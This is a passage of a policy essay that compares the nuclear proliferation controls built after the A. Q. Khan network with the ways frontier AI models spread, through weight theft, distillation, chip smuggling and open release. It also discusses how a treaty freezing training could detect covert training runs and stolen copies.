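President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003, before the *BBC China* sailed. Eleven governments agreed to search ships and aircraft in their territory for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles and the parts to make them, and to share intelligence. The United States also made agreements with Liberia and Panama, where many of the world's merchant ships are registered, under which it may assume consent if a request to board a ship goes unanswered for two hours. More than 100 states have since endorsed the initiative, which has no treaty or headquarters.

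In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to make it a crime for non-state groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or help others do so. States must also account for sensitive materials, guard them, and control their borders and exports. Braun and Chyba call this lawmaking because the Council normally responds to particular crises. The resolution bound even countries that had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Pakistan. In 2022 the Council extended the mandate of the resolution's oversight committee by ten years.

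Braun and Chyba saw weaknesses in both ship searches and Resolution 1540. Searchers need to know which ship to search, small packages are easy to miss, and some countries along the smuggling routes may not take part. Resolution 1540 calls for "appropriate" controls without specifying which exports to refuse to which countries, and a weak government can't enforce it in territory it doesn't control. They proposed that states export nuclear goods only to countries with an Additional Protocol in good standing, which would have applied the same test to every country.

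Neither response works very well against a deal between governments. Resolution 1540 is aimed mainly at people like Khan acting for themselves, but if Pakistan's leaders approved the North Korean barter, the main culprit was a state. The two responses also can't stop know-how from spreading. Once workers at a Malaysian factory have learned to make centrifuge parts, governments can seize the parts at sea, but the workers still know how to make more. Braun and Chyba therefore wanted governments to reduce the demand for weapons too, through security guarantees, help with energy and efforts to ease regional conflicts.

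### How frontier models spread

AI models and the means of making them already spread through theft, copying of a model's behaviour, chip smuggling and open release. Much of the recent evidence comes from American developers, who lose business when others catch up. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), for example, argues for tighter export controls on China, where the company's main foreign competitors are based.

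Thieves would most want a model's weights, because the weights are the finished model. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum, The Verge reported. The largest model had 65 billion parameters and was not among the strongest of the day. Thieves have also taken knowledge about how to train models. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. These cases may be a poor guide to what spies have achieved, because a government that had stolen a frontier model would not announce it, and the victim might not know.

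Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The copy learns much of what the original can do, although its makers never see the original's weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models by exchanging more than 16 million messages with them through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of the messages to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google have complained of the same practice. Anthropic wants Congress to state that such distillation is illegal, which suggests that existing law is unclear.

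Smuggled chips are the closest match to Khan's trade, because they are physical goods that pass through intermediaries. Anthropic cites a 2026 case in which American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Assuming a server with eight chips costs $300,000, that is about 67,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 43 days at the speed assumed in earlier examples. This is one alleged scheme, and Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is ten times larger.

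Companies can also use the chips remotely. According to Anthropic, the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American law at the time restricted selling the chips but not renting them remotely. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. The Commerce Department restricted such rentals in November. The arrangement resembled one of Braun and Chyba's rings, with one country providing the machines and another the expertise, but it was apparently lawful.

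Open release needs no intermediary, because anyone can download the weights once the developer publishes them. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 this way in January 2026. Anthropic cites an independent assessment published that April, which found that the model refused requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far less often than leading American models did. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. However, Anthropic also says that Chinese developers seem to be starting to keep their best models to themselves. If so, the most capable models may become harder to get lawfully as they become more dangerous.

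| Channel | Closest nuclear case | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A stolen bomb, of which there is no confirmed case | Chips to run the model |
| Distillation | None | A model of its own, and chips to train it further |
| Smuggled chips | Centrifuge parts on the *BBC China* | Engineers, data and weeks or months of training |
| Open release | The Smyth Report of 1945 | Chips to run the model |

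The US government published the Smyth Report, its official account of how it built the atomic bomb, on 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how Soviet engineers used the report as a general guide and a checklist of problems to solve. But it deliberately left out crucial details, and its readers still had to build reactors and separation plants. An open model leaves out much less. Its users may not know how the developer trained it, but they don't need to know that to run it.

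### What Khan's customers still had to do

Enrichment is slow, and that protected the nuclear rules from Khan. Iran made its first deal with his network in 1987 and was still assembling its pilot plant at Natanz in early 2003. Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya might have finished its plant in another four or five years if nobody had exposed the network. A customer had to assemble thousands of delicate machines, feed them uranium gas, run them for months and then turn the product into a weapon. The work could fail or be noticed at any of these stages.

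Running a copied model takes only chips and some software. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. That is a thousand times the size of the Tinners' archive, but it still fits on one portable drive. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips can hold the model. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring, which is too few for secret training but enough to run a copy of a very large model.

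One copy on 16 chips would not make a state powerful, though it could help a few dozen people write software or look for flaws in a rival's networks. The uses that might bring a decisive advantage, such as automating AI research, need thousands of copies working at once. A cluster of 100,000 chips could run 6,250 copies, each handling several tasks, and a state that had secretly trained a model on such a cluster could start running them there the day training finished. A state with few chips would gain much less from a stolen model. A lack of chips therefore constrains a state in part as a lack of enriched uranium does, but it limits how much the state can do with a model, not whether it can use one.

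Horowitz and Kahn doubt that controls on chips can limit the spread of frontier models for long. They think Chinese companies could in time learn to make what only a handful of firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States make now, and that export controls give them a reason to try. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Export controls on chips may therefore work for longer than Horowitz and Kahn expected, but neither forecast covers a period as long as the decades for which the world has controlled plutonium.

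Information can also make up for a shortage of materials. After the war, the United States and Britain bought up most of the world's good uranium ore. The remaining poor ore would have made a uranium bomb slow and expensive to build, but the Soviet Union could use it to breed plutonium. Two spies in the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, had independently given Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists copied for their first test in 1949. The failure to protect secrets therefore weakened the controls on ore. A state short of chips could likewise benefit from stealing efficient training methods. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the value of these methods depends on how much progress comes from ideas and how much from scale. It adds that a researcher's sense of which problems are worth pursuing is very hard to steal.

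A copied AI model becomes outdated faster than a copied bomb design. The Chinese warhead design found in Libya dated from the 1960s, and a bomb built from it would still have destroyed a city. A copied model does not improve, while its rivals do. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the best public models can handle tasks about three times as long after six months. This makes theft less worrying in an open race, because a thief has to keep stealing newer models to keep up.

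Under a treaty that froze training, however, nobody would be allowed to build a better model, so a copy would not fall behind and would stay valuable for longer. A covert model that was the best in the world when it was trained would also remain the best until someone broke the treaty or the treaty ended. Copies go out of date quickly in today's market, but that should not reassure anyone who wants to freeze training.

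Leaks might also shorten a cheater's lead, though a covert model would probably keep its lead longer than a commercial one does. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and spies probably shortened it. Anthropic puts the American lead in AI at "at least several months", and thinks the United States could extend it to between 12 and 24 months by 2028 if it shut off smuggled or rented chips and distillation. That implies these leaks shorten the lead by much of a year or more. But rivals can only distil a model whose answers they can see, and an owner hiding a model would not publish its weights. Rivals would have to steal the model, and to do that they would have to know it existed.

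### Catching a run before anyone copies the model

In the nuclear cases, inspectors and spies could be years late and still do some good. The network had been supplying Iran for 16 years when the *BBC China* sailed, yet neither Iran nor Libya had a bomb. Governments that discovered a covert training run late would not have that time, because the model would be ready to use. Daley warned that a system that detects runs late would provide information but no warning. He wants continuous checks during training and a quick way to challenge a suspicious run. He points out that a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and so produces evidence before the model is complete.

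The search becomes much harder after the training run. Inspectors who recover half of a stolen 8 kg significant quantity of plutonium probably leave the thief without a bomb. Finding one copy of a model proves that the owner cheated, but the owner can still use any other copies, so inspectors have to find every copy to undo the violation.

Suppose each copy is in a different place and inspectors have the same independent chance, q, of finding each one. With k copies, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^k, and their chance of finding them all is q^k.

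| Copies | Chance of finding at least one, if q is 50% | Chance of finding all, if q is 50% | Chance of finding all, if q is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 81% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 59% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 35% |

Extra copies make the cheater more likely to be caught but less likely to lose the model. Real searches for the copies would not be independent of one another, since a defector might reveal every location at once or know of only one. Inspectors also could not verify that there were 10 copies and not 11. Swiss officials could destroy the Tinners' files, but not copies of the design in Bangkok.

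The deadline for detecting a covert run should therefore fall well before training ends. Developers save copies of a model throughout training so that they can resume after a fault, and a half-trained model is already useful. Governments would also need to agree beforehand that inspectors may halt a suspicious run while they investigate, since referring a case to a council in Vienna or New York might take longer than the run.

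Late detection would still be useful. If governments knew that a secret model existed, they could watch for large groups of chips running it, tighten controls on chips, resume their own training and repair the software it might attack. But controls on running models, which Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid, could only limit the scale of the damage. A state that had hidden 100,000 chips well enough to train the model could probably also keep them hidden while running it.

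No deadline would stop a state from stealing the weights of a rival's best lawful model. The state would then not need a large training run, so monitors of chips and power would have nothing to find. It could improve the model in secret with much less compute than the original took. An agreement that relied on detecting training runs would therefore have to require every developer to protect its weights, much as Resolution 1540 requires states to guard sensitive materials. Otherwise a state could get around the limit by stealing from the least careful company.

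Some proposals for stricter inspection would make theft easier. Khan worked at the plant at Almelo and had lawful access to the designs he took. Choussat and Khoja's resident inspectors would also be insiders, with a foreign employer. Inspectors who could read a company's records but not copy them, and who never had access to weights, would be a smaller risk, though it is easier to promise such limits than to prove that they hold. The company's own staff would remain a risk in any case.

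When weights leaked, the other parties might be unable to tell whether they had been stolen or given away. Pakistan said that Khan had acted alone, and outsiders still don't know how far that was true. A government that wanted an ally to have a forbidden model could hand it over and claim it had been stolen. Negotiators could reduce the temptation by holding each state responsible for its companies' weights, whether it sold them or lost them. This rule would sometimes penalize honest victims of espionage, and the most advanced developers, whose weights are most worth stealing, would be the first to object.
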